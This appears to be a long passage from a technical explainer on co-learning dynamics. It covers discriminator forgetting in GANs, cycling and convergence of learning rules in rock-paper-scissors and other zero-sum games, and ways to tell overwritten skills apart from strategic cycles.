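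Recent work on language models uses the same technique. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a model to answer questions by reinforcement learning. A critic compares each of the model's answers with an expert's and tries to pick out the expert's, and the model earns a reward when the critic picks wrongly or declares a tie. The model learned to cycle through a fixed set of tricks for fooling the critic, so Cai and colleagues draw half of the critic's comparisons from a buffer of all the model's past answers. Damani and colleagues likewise draw half of their discriminator's fakes from recent outputs and half at random from all earlier ones. They also skip updating the discriminator when it already classifies at least 80% of the latest batch correctly, which keeps it from getting too far ahead of the generator.

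Deepfake detectors face a slower version of the problem because companies and researchers keep releasing new image generators. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) reports that a replay buffer of 10,000 or 20,000 images greatly reduced forgetting of older generators. Evidently, one network could learn to recognise new fakes while still catching most old ones.

### Oscillation without forgetting

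GANs might also oscillate because of how two opposing gradient updates interact, regardless of what the discriminator remembers. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this with a GAN that has only two parameters, θ and ψ. The real data are a single point at 0. The generator produces a single point at θ, and the discriminator gives each point x the score ψx, so ψ is the slope of a straight line.

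Suppose the fake starts to the right of 0. The discriminator tilts its line so that points further left score higher, and the generator moves the fake left. When the fake reaches 0, the slope is at its steepest, so the fake overshoots. The discriminator then tilts its line the other way, and the process repeats on the other side. With infinitely small steps, θ and ψ circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, as two learners can in rock-paper-scissors. When both networks update at the same time with steps of any fixed size, they spiral outward.

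The discriminator doesn't overwrite a skill in this example, because a straight line could never score fakes on both sides of 0 below the real point at the same time. Mescheder and colleagues make the system converge without storing old fakes by adding a gradient penalty, which raises the discriminator's loss for any slope at the real data.

Thanh-Tung and Tran interpret gradient penalties as a remedy for forgetting. Such a penalty tends to make the discriminator's score peak at each real data point, so fakes on every side of that point score lower, whether they are old or new. In their MNIST experiment, a related penalty kept the scores of old fakes steadily below 0.5. This explanation can't apply to the two-number GAN, because its discriminator is a straight line and has no peak, so the penalty must work there by damping the rotation.

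They also gave the discriminator in this toy problem a small hidden layer so that its score could form a peak. When it trained only on the current fake, its score still rose steadily in one direction and the system kept oscillating. Adding one old fake from the other side of 0 produced a peak at the real point and left only small fluctuations. Damping and memory can therefore each reduce the oscillation in this toy problem.

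*Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) proves that GANs with common losses converge near an equilibrium even under strong rotation, if training follows the gradients continuously and no part of the motion is pure rotation. The two-number GAN is an example of pure rotation. Ordinary training takes finite steps, so it can still oscillate where the continuous version would converge.

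More recent GANs can perform well without a memory for old fakes. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combines gradient penalties on real and fake images with a loss that scores each fake relative to a real image. On a test with 1,000 kinds of image, the resulting generator produced all 1,000. A generator trained with the classic loss and the same penalties produced 693, and training failed with either loss when the penalty covered only real images. Huang and colleagues also avoid momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into the next one, because it can make GAN training less stable. Thanh-Tung and Tran had recommended it as a simple form of memory.

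The experiments show that discriminators forget old fakes and that several remedies for forgetting also improve GANs, but they don't show how much of the instability forgetting causes, because each remedy has other effects. Liang and colleagues concede that one can view EWC as a way of slowing the discriminator, weight by weight. Replay changes the objective. In the eight-cluster example, if half the fakes come from B and half from a buffer that covers all eight clusters evenly, the best score at the other seven clusters falls from 1 to 0.67. This weakens the generator's incentive to move even if the discriminator forgets nothing.

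A more informative experiment would compare EWC with a penalty of the same overall strength whose importance values had been shuffled among the weights. Both would slow the discriminator about equally, but only EWC would protect the weights that mattered for old fakes. The closest existing comparison pits EWC against the penalty that pulls all weights equally toward their past average. EWC did better by 0.36 points, but the two penalties also differed in strength and in how quickly they discounted the past.

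### Classifier, discriminator and agent

The discriminator shares some features with a classifier and others with a game-playing agent:

| | Classifier | Discriminator | Agent in co-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a task | A set of labelled examples | Telling real images from one stage's fakes | Earning a high payoff against one opponent policy |
| Who changes the task | The experimenter | The generator, through updates that make its fakes harder to detect | The other agents, through updates that raise their own payoffs |
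| When it changes | At a marked boundary | Gradually, throughout training | Gradually, or at each swap when agents take turns |
| What the learner loses | Accuracy on earlier classes | The ability to reject earlier fakes | Payoff against earlier opponents |
| Who notices | Anyone who tests the old classes | The generator, whose old fakes work again | An opponent that returns to an old strategy |
| Correct response to old material | Stays the same | "Fake", whatever the generator does now | Fixed for one known opponent, but may lose to another |

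The last row shows the main difference. A picture the generator made at step 3,000 is still a fake at step 200,000, so the designer can store it with its label and train the discriminator on it at any time. As long as fakes differ visibly from real images, rejecting one never requires accepting another, so a single discriminator can in principle reject them all. Any failure to do so comes from its training or its limited size.

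An agent may have no such option. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy that always beats rock loses to scissors, and no policy beats all three fixed choices. Even perfect memory of every earlier opponent would not change this.

The discriminator faces a similar conflict when fakes coincide with real data, as when the generator collapses onto a real cluster, because it cannot reject the fakes without also rejecting real images. If past fakes were spread evenly over all eight clusters and the discriminator trained on the whole history, its best score would be 0.5 everywhere, so the generator would gain nothing by moving from one cluster to the next.

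## Co-learning dynamics in rock-paper-scissors, step by step

In rock-paper-scissors, a policy needs only three numbers: the probabilities r, p and s of playing rock, paper and scissors. With no network involved, one skill cannot overwrite another, yet co-learning still produces agents that lose to their earlier selves. Zhou and colleagues use this game as their worked example. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the agent's average payoff against an opponent with probabilities r′, p′ and s′ is

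V = rs′ + pr′ + sp′ − rp′ − ps′ − sr′

The three positive terms are the chances of winning with each action, and the three negative terms are the chances of losing. The opponent's payoff is −V. In co-learning, each player moves its probabilities in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest:

- gradient for the agent: (s′ − p′, r′ − s′, p′ − r′)
- gradient for the opponent: (s − p, r − s, p − r)

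If the opponent plays rock more often than paper or scissors, the agent raises its probability of paper and lowers that of scissors. The agent's own probabilities don't appear in its gradient, so it keeps moving toward paper even when it already plays paper often. Zhou and colleagues plot the two policies over training and report that they oscillate without converging.

The oscillating agent would still break even, on average, against an opponent drawn uniformly at random from all possible policies, as would the equilibrium policy (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Oscillating hurts the agent only against particular opponents.

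### A circle around the equilibrium

Let x be the policy's deviation from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and let A be the payoff matrix, with the agent's action in the rows and the opponent's in the columns:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The payoff is then x · Ax′, and the agent's gradient is Ax′. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent, so x′ = x. If the steps are tiny, the policy follows

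dx/dt = Ax

The dot product x · Ax is the agent's payoff against itself, which is zero. The policy therefore always moves at right angles to its deviation, and its distance from the equilibrium stays constant. Ax is √3 times as long as x, so the policy moves around a circle at √3 radians per unit of time and completes a lap in 2π/√3, or about 3.63, units.

Now let the agent play a copy of itself from a time T ago. The current policy is ahead of the old one by an angle of √3T. Multiplying the old deviation by A turns it forward by a quarter of a circle and stretches it by √3, and the dot product with the current deviation gives

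payoff against the policy from T ago = √3 |x|² sin(√3T)

Suppose the agent starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with too much rock. Then |x|² is 1/24, and the payoff swings between 0.072 and −0.072.

| Time | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.91 | 0.333 | 0.478 | 0.189 | +0.072 |
| 1.81 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0 |
| 2.72 | 0.333 | 0.189 | 0.478 | −0.072 |
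| 3.63 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

At time 0.91, the agent playing against its starting policy wins about seven more games per hundred than it loses. At time 2.72, it loses to that policy by the same margin, and its forgetting score (the best earlier payoff minus the current one) is 0.144. A quarter of a lap later it breaks even, and at time 4.53 it is winning again. Its payoff against its training partner is zero throughout, so the training curve stays flat.

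The dot product from the first section explains the timing. For the gradients against the old self and the current self, it equals 3|x|² cos(√3T). While the old self is less than a quarter of a lap behind, the dot product is positive, so training still improves the result against the old self. Between a quarter and three quarters of a lap, the dot product is negative, and every update makes that result worse.

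Perfect memory would not help here either. Over a full lap, the agent's past policies average out to the equilibrium, and every policy earns zero against the equilibrium, so a policy that beats some past policies must lose to others. This is because rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic, whereas in most games general skill also matters.

Two agents that start from different policies behave much the same way. If their deviations are x and y, the sum x + y circles in one direction and the difference x − y in the other, and both keep a constant length. Each agent therefore traces an ellipse (or in special cases a circle or a straight line) with the same period of 3.63.

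### Real steps lead outwards

A computer takes steps of some finite size h, so the new deviation is x + hAx. Since Ax is at right angles to x, Pythagoras' theorem gives

|x_new|² = (1 + 3h²) |x|²

Each step follows the tangent of the policy's circle, so the policy lands slightly outside it. With h = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 3% per step. From (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the 53rd step would give rock a negative probability, so the policy has reached the edge of the allowed range. Smaller steps only delay this. Over a training time t, the squared distance grows by a factor of about e^(3ht), so halving the step halves the exponent. Shrinking the steps over time can keep the growth finite, but no step brings the policy closer to equilibrium.

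If two agents take turns updating, each responding to the other's newest policy, the outward drift disappears as long as the steps are small. Their policies still circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

The policy's behavior at the edge depends on how the algorithm keeps the probabilities valid. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, study gradient descent that keeps a running total of each action's payoffs and plays the valid policy closest to that total. They prove that once the totals pass a certain level, every later policy lies on the edge, with at least one action at probability zero. If the steps are large enough, the policy goes to the corners, where the agent plays a single action every time. It cycles from rock to paper to scissors, staying longer at each corner as training goes on. By then, the agent loses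 every game against one of its earlier selves.

Other common update rules also move outwards, including multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) prove in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that this rule moves away from any equilibrium that uses all the actions and towards the boundary, even if the two players use different or decreasing step sizes. Cheung (2018) proves in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that the rule converges to the boundary with any constant step size. He notes that some researchers had expected it to behave like its continuous-time version, which keeps returning close to where it started.

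### Why the average converges when the latest policy does not

The centre of the circle is the equilibrium, so the average of the agent's policies over a lap is an equilibrium policy, although the agent never plays it. For any training time t, integrating dx/dt = Ax gives

A x̄ = (x(t) − x(0)) / t

where x̄ is the average deviation so far. The left side lists what each action would earn against the average policy. The top of the fraction can never exceed the diameter of the circle, so an opponent's possible winnings against the average shrink in proportion to 1/t. Against the latest policy, the best counter-action always wins at least 0.14 per game, however long training lasts.

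*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that both things happen together in a large class of games and learning rules. These rules, called follow the regularised leader, add up each action's payoffs so far and play the policy with the highest total payoff minus a penalty. The penalty, called a regulariser, keeps the policy from jumping straight to the best action, and different penalties give gradient descent and multiplicative weights. In a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, the continuous-time version returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, for almost any starting point. The proof shows that a certain quantity stays constant, as |x| does on the circle, and that the motion preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points cannot collapse onto an equilibrium.

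If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. They settle completely only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses just one action in it.

The average policies do well because these rules have low regret. A player's regret is what the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight minus what the player earned. If the two players' combined regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average policies converge to equilibrium, but their latest policies need not. The corner-cycling gradient descent of Lazarsfeld and colleagues has regret of order √T after T rounds, so its average approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, note that researchers often describe such rules as "converging" although the policies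 themselves diverge.

### Fictitious play

The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, writes out the sequence for rock-paper-scissors. If ties go to rock first and then to paper, both players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The runs lengthen because each new round changes the average of past play less than the one before. After 900 rounds, each player has chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times. The best reply to that average wins only 0.022 per game, and after 90,000 rounds it wins 0.0022. But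 the latest policy is always a single action, which loses every game to the action played two runs earlier.

Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at a rate of at least 1/√t, as it does here. The measure is the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response against the other's average. Wang disproved the conjecture with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), and in which no ties occur after the first round. (An earlier counterexample from 2014 relied on breaking ties in the worst possible way.)

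In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) show that no single rate t^(−c), with c > 0, bounds the gap in every game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they extend rock-paper-scissors to a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player, in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). With 20 actions (k = 4), the rate is t^(−1/4), so halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds, versus four times as many in rock-paper-scissors. They worked on the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in the proof assistant Lean.

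*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2023) introduces a small change that can speed up fictitious play. Each player works out how the opponent would respond to the player's own average so far, adds that response to the opponent's average, and plays the best reply to the result. This shortens the long runs and, in rock-paper-scissors, improves the rate to 1/t, though the guarantee still covers only the players' averages. In 1,000 random games with 30 actions per player, the variant was ahead essentially every time after each method had made about 130 best-response calculations.

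The average is hard to use for an agent built from a neural network, because averaging the weights of several networks doesn't average their behaviour. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) calls weight averaging prohibitive, in particular because the game between two networks in training is not convex-concave, the condition under which the average is known to be an equilibrium. A designer can instead save past policies, as opponent pools do, and pick one at random before each game. Averages also don't help an agent that is in use while it learns. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) gives this as the reason for seeking guarantees on the current policy.

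### Updates that make the latest policy converge

The outward drift comes from using the gradient at the start of each step. If the agent could use the gradient at the end of the step, the new deviation would satisfy x_new = x + hAx_new. Rearranging this as x = x_new − hAx_new and applying Pythagoras' theorem again shows that the squared distance would shrink by a factor of 1 + 3h². But the agent would need to know its next policy, and its opponent's, before computing them.

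Two practical methods approximate this backward step. The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position. The optimistic method uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which is what the next gradient would be if the gradient changed by the same amount again. It needs only one new gradient per step.

A third approach, regularisation, pulls the policy toward a reference point such as equal probabilities. The table compares the methods for h = 0.1, where τ is the strength of this pull.

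| Update | New deviation | Squared distance after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x + hAx | × 1.030 |
| Backward step | x + hAx_new | × 0.971 |
| Extragradient | x + hA(x + hAx) | × 0.971 |
| Optimistic | x + 2hAx − hAx_previous | × 0.969 (long-run average) |
| Regularised, τ = 0.5 | x + h(Ax − τx) | × 0.933 |

With the extragradient method, the policy gets ten times closer to equilibrium in about 156 steps. In this example, the extragradient method converges for any step size below 0.58, and the optimistic method converges for any step size below 0.33.

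Regularisation looks best in the table because the equilibrium happens to be equal probabilities. If beating scissors with rock is worth 2 points instead, the equilibrium moves to (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), but with τ = 0.5 the policy settles at about (0.28, 0.49, 0.22), where an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.06 points per game. The designer can remove this error by weakening the pull over time, or by moving the reference point to the agent's own recent policy, because the pull then disappears once the policy stops changing. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (2026) avoids regularisation by using the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, an older rule from game theory.

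### What the theorems require

Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020) prove in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* that the latest policies of the optimistic gradient method with a constant step approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T. The game must be smooth, which limits how fast gradients can change, and monotone, a condition that two-player zero-sum games with a payoff matrix satisfy. Later work extended the rate to policies that must remain valid probabilities, with constants that depend only on the number of actions and the size of the payoffs.

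Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) had already shown in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that the optimistic version of multiplicative weights also converges. Their theorem requires a small step size and a game with only one equilibrium, and it does not give a convergence rate.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Kroer and colleagues, 2024) explains why a convergence rate was hard to find. It constructs games with two actions per player in which one player's equilibrium policy almost always plays the same action. Early in training, that action builds up a large lead in the player's running total. When the players come near the equilibrium, this player should start to mix in the other action, but the lead takes many rounds to shrink. Meanwhile, the opponent keeps adapting, and both players move away from the equilibrium again.

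The delay grows as the games' parameter δ shrinks, and the duality gap is still a constant after 1/δ rounds. Optimistic multiplicative weights therefore has no speed guarantee that covers all games of a given size. The optimistic gradient method avoids the delay because it stores only its current policy, so it loses the surplus in favour of the leading action when that policy reaches the edge of the allowed range. Cai and colleagues call this property forgetfulness. An agent that forgets old payoff totals takes less time to reach a policy that no earlier opponent can beat than an agent that keeps them.

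In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) prove a faster rate for individual games. Harmonic games are games of conflict that can have many players, and they include every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions. In these games, the distance to equilibrium under optimistic or extragradient updates is at most a constant times exp(−γη²t), where η is the step size and γ > 0 depends on the game and the starting point. This does not contradict the result of Cai and colleagues, because γ can be extremely small.

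The theorem no longer requires a unique equilibrium, but it does require a regulariser from a family that includes the entropy penalty behind multiplicative weights, a regularity condition that holds automatically when players interact in pairs, and a step size of at most 1/880, or less in many games. The proof generalises the table above. Plain updates raise a measure of energy at every step, backward steps lower it, and optimistic and extragradient updates are close enough to backward steps that they lower it too. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also prove that plain updates in pairwise games move the policies away from equilibrium at an exponential rate until the policies near the boundary.

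These results assume that each player learns the exact average payoff of every action. A learning agent usually sees only the payoff of the actions chosen in the game it has just played. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026), average policies can still converge at t^(−1/2) with this feedback, but the latest policy cannot converge faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability.

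One way to make the latest policy converge under these conditions is to play the average policy. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) adapts a framework that does this in phases. In each phase, an inner algorithm proposes a new policy, but the players use policies close to the average of all proposals so far and feed the resulting payoff estimates back to the inner algorithm. The policies they play then converge because the average does.

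Hait and colleagues show that the latest policies can converge as fast as the average policies if each player also sees which action the opponent took. Their algorithm estimates the payoff matrix, occasionally solves a regularised version of the estimated game, and converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* also achieves the best possible dependence on the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors.

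None of these theorems covers deep networks. They apply when a policy's payoff is a simple function of the numbers being updated, as V is of r, p and s, but a network's payoff is not a simple function of its weights. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes that even for two-player zero-sum games with such simple payoffs, researchers don't yet fully understand the best attainable convergence rate.

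Even when the latest policy converges, the agent can lose to its own earlier policies along the way. With extragradient steps of 0.1 from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), it loses 0.048 per game to its starting policy after 27 steps and 0.029 after 62. Once it reaches equilibrium, it breaks even against every earlier opponent. Because it once won at least 0.06 per game against its starting policy, its forgetting score stays positive even though no opponent can exploit it.

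## Two causes: overwritten skills and games with no best policy

There are two reasons an agent in co-learning can start losing to an opponent it once beat. Later training can overwrite the skills it used to win, as when the image generator could no longer produce the digits it had learned earlier. Or the strategy that beats a new opponent can lose to the old one, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Overwriting means that new training changes weights an old skill needed, even though other weights would let the same network do well against every opponent. Strategic conflict means that no single policy can beat all the opponents in question, so a gain against one brings a loss against another. The gradients for an old and a new opponent can oppose each other in both cases, so the dot product from the first section cannot distinguish the two causes.

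"Doing well" has to mean winning here. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy at least breaks even against everyone, so opponents never conflict if the agent only wants to avoid losing. A conflict may also need more than two opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that plays rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10% beats an opponent who always plays rock by 0.2 per game and one who always plays scissors by 0.3. No policy can beat both of them and an opponent who always plays paper.

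### Explanations that start from the network

Qin, Pang and Yu (2019), in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, consider two players who take turns learning against a fixed opponent. They note that a policy can start losing to opponents it used to defeat, and they attribute this to backpropagation, which calculates how to change every weight in a network. Training against a new opponent has unknown effects on weights that were already well trained. But they add that when agents learn independently and at the same time, training is unstable "irrespective of what policy model is used", so forgetting may also have a cause outside the network.

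Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019), in *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting. They trained simulated robots to wrestle against the latest version of themselves, using a method that keeps the policy close to its earlier versions. The final agents beat almost all their past selves and lost narrowly to a few from late in training. Several agents trained with standard algorithms lost to a large share of their past selves.

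This result is consistent with both overwriting and strategic conflict. Pulling agents toward their past policies also reduces the cycling in rock-paper-scissors, where there is nothing to overwrite. Each agent also faced only past versions of itself, so the compared agents met different opponents.

Research on coevolution, in which populations of programs evolve by competing, treats forgetting and cycling as separate problems. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) lists cyclic dynamics alongside "coevolutionary forgetting", in which a population loses the ability to beat an opponent as it evolves. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), Watson and Pollack pointed out in 2001 that cycling is more likely when the game itself contains cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

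### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, look for the cause in the game. Self-play, they argue, assumes that an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Whether this holds depends on the payoff φ(v, w) of agent v against agent w, where φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w) and a tie counts zero. The payoff can be v's win rate minus a half, or the log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of v's wins divided by its losses. They distinguish three kinds of game:

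- *Transitive.* Each agent has a rating f, and φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).
- *Monotonic.* The payoff is σ(f(v) − f(w)), where σ is an increasing function. The Elo ratings used in chess work this way, with 1/(1 + e^(−αx)) turning a rating difference x into a win probability.
- *Cyclic.* For every agent v, the average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w is zero, so wins against some agents balance losses against others.

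In a transitive game, the gradient of the payoff is ∇f(v) against every opponent, so a small step that helps against the latest opponent helps equally against every earlier one. In a monotonic game, the gradient points in the same direction but shrinks when the ratings are far apart. Agents don't forget in either kind of game, as long as the steps are small and the gradients are accurate.

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The transitive part is f(v) − f(w), where f(v) is the average payoff of v against all agents. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting this from the payoff φ(v, w). It is cyclic because its average over w is f(v) − f(v) plus the average of f, which is zero because one agent's win is another's loss.

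Payoffs can have a cyclic part even when the agents don't beat one another in a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and A beats C in 94%, as Elo ratings would predict. If the payoff is the win rate minus a half, the average payoffs are 0.247 for A, 0 for B and −0.247 for C. Using these averages as ratings, the differences between them predict a payoff for A of 0.247 against B and 0.494 against C, but the actual payoffs are 0.300 and 0.441. Subtracting the predictions from the actual payoffs leaves 0.053 and −0.053. These remainders are part of a weak cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though A beats C in 94% of games.

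In this example, using log-odds instead of win rates removes the cyclic part, but that doesn't always work. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a game in which one player narrowly beats two others, and the second player beats the third heavily. The order is consistent, but the first player's log-odds against the third are not the sum of the first's against the second and the second's against the third. As a result, Elo can rank the second player above the first.

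Overwriting can cause even a real cycle among checkpoints. The agents v and w in this theory are networks with particular weights, so the payoff φ depends on the network's design as well as the rules of the game, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out. If a network overwrites an old skill and its later versions lose to an early one, the payoffs between those versions contain a cycle, even if a better-trained network could beat them all.

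### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game as their basic example of a cyclic game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This is the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats every agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every agent less than half a turn clockwise from it. An agent at the centre ties with everyone.

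In self-play with tiny steps, an agent following the gradient moves clockwise around the centre, in the same kind of orbit as in rock-paper-scissors. The table shows an agent that starts at (1, 0) and saves a checkpoint every sixth of an orbit.

| Checkpoint | Position | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.5, −0.866) | 0.866 | | | |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.866) | 0.866 | 0.866 | | |
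| 4 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.866 | 0.866 | |
| 5 | (−0.5, 0.866) | −0.866 | 0 | 0.866 | 0.866 |

For example, checkpoint 5 scores (−0.5 × 0) − (0.866 × 1) = −0.866 against checkpoint 1. If the payoffs are log-odds, it wins about 30% of those games.

Up to checkpoint 3, progress looks perfect because each version beats all the earlier ones. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, a set of agents in a disc game either has a fully consistent order or forms a single cycle. The agents form a cycle when the disc's centre lies inside the shape that encloses their positions. Here, that first happens with checkpoint 5.

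### Games shaped like spinning tops

Most games that people play reward general skill, so what matters in practice is how much cycling they also contain. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that such games are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of similar skill. The shape is widest in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrows toward both the best and the worst play.

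"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that some games contain very long cycles of strategies. In the proof, each player uses harmless opening moves to signal its strategy. The players then look up who should win in a fixed table and play accordingly. Half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits of signalling, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But these strategies lose on purpose when the table requires it, so the proof doesn't show that an agent trying to win would enter such a cycle.

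The experiments give better evidence on this point. Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games. Eight were small, such as noughts and crosses, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each of these, they built about 1,000 agents from search programs of varying strength, including some that tried to lose. For the ninth game, StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from AlphaStar's training.

To measure the width, they found an equilibrium among all the agents in a game, set aside the agents in it as one cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium contains only that agent. A game with a consistent order therefore produces clusters of one, even if its win rates aren't additive. This makes the measure safer than the size of the cyclic part. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength. In Colonel Blotto, a game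 from economics in which players divide troops among battlefields, the clusters kept growing with strength.

The paper notes that its StarCraft agents had trained to beat their predecessors, so the shape may reflect AlphaStar's training rather than StarCraft as a whole.

Two later studies looked at human players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used over one billion online games and found the most cycling at middle ratings and less at both ends. Middle ratings also have the most players, so a wider mix of styles there may explain part of the peak. *JiangJun* (2023) found a similar shape in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. It filled in missing match-ups with Elo predictions, which cannot contain cycles, so its estimate of the width is less reliable. It also shows a cycle among the training checkpoints of an AlphaZero-style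 Xiangqi program, and either cause could explain that cycle.

If the hypothesis is right, strategic conflict should do the most damage in the middle of training and fade as agents approach the best possible play. Czarnecki and colleagues add that agents that use search or first imitate human experts start at a higher skill level, and so need less protection against cycles.

### How progress can hide a cycle

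Suppose that an agent's rating rises at a steady rate g while its style circles at angular speed w, as in the disc game. Its payoff against its own version from a time T ago is

gT + a sin(wT)

where a is the most that style alone can win or lose. This is never negative if g/(aw) is at least −sin(x)/x for every positive x, where x = wT. The largest value of −sin(x)/x is about 0.217, which occurs at x ≈ 4.49, or 0.72 of a lap. The agent therefore never loses to an earlier self if

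g ≥ 0.217aw

The rating must therefore rise by at least 1.36a per lap. In the table, a = 0.5 and the payoffs are treated as log-odds, so the threshold is 0.68 per lap.

| Age of the earlier self | Win rate if rating gains 0.4 per lap | Win rate if rating gains 0.8 per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a lap | 65% | 67% |
| Half a lap | 55% | 60% |
| Three quarters of a lap | 45% | 52% |
| One lap | 60% | 69% |
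| One and three quarter laps | 55% | 71% |

The faster learner beats all its earlier selves, but its style circles just as widely and as fast as the slower learner's. A rival with the same rating and the right style would still beat it in 62% of games. The cycle shows up as a dip in the learner's win rate against its version from three quarters of a lap earlier. If g is greater than aw, the dip disappears, and the older a version is, the easier it is to beat.

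A cycle can also stay hidden until late in training. If the agent's rating stops rising near the end, the agent starts losing to its own versions from after that point, although its style cycles as it did before. The spinning-top hypothesis suggests a partial remedy, because the cyclic effect should shrink as the agent nears the best play.

### Tests that would separate the causes

One way to tell the two causes apart is to train a new network of the same size and design against the current opponent and all the earlier ones together. If it beats them all, one network could have held every skill, so overwriting caused the forgetting. The test must include the opponents in between because, as the rock-paper-scissors mixture shows, a policy may be able to beat both an old opponent and the current one even in a purely cyclic game.

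If the fresh network fails, it may be too small or have trained too little. To check this, the experimenter can tell the network at the start of each game which opponent it faces. If it now beats them all, it is large enough to learn a separate response to each opponent, and the difficulty was finding one policy that works against all of them.

The other test replaces the network with a table that stores separate action probabilities for every situation, and trains this agent against the latest opponent only. If the table-based agent cycles too, shared weights are not needed to explain the loss. The combined results would point to different causes:

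| Fresh network against all opponents | Table-based agent against the latest opponent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beats them all | Keeps beating old ones | Overwriting through weights shared between situations |
| Beats them all | Loses to old ones | Overwriting without such sharing, because training stopped rewarding the old answer |
| Cannot beat them all | Loses to old ones | Strategic conflict |
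| Cannot beat them all | Keeps beating old ones | A network that is too small or poorly trained |

The second row could apply to the scouting policy in the invented strategy game from the first section. If scouting takes any time or resources, even a table-based agent would stop doing it during a long run of games against opponents that never attack.

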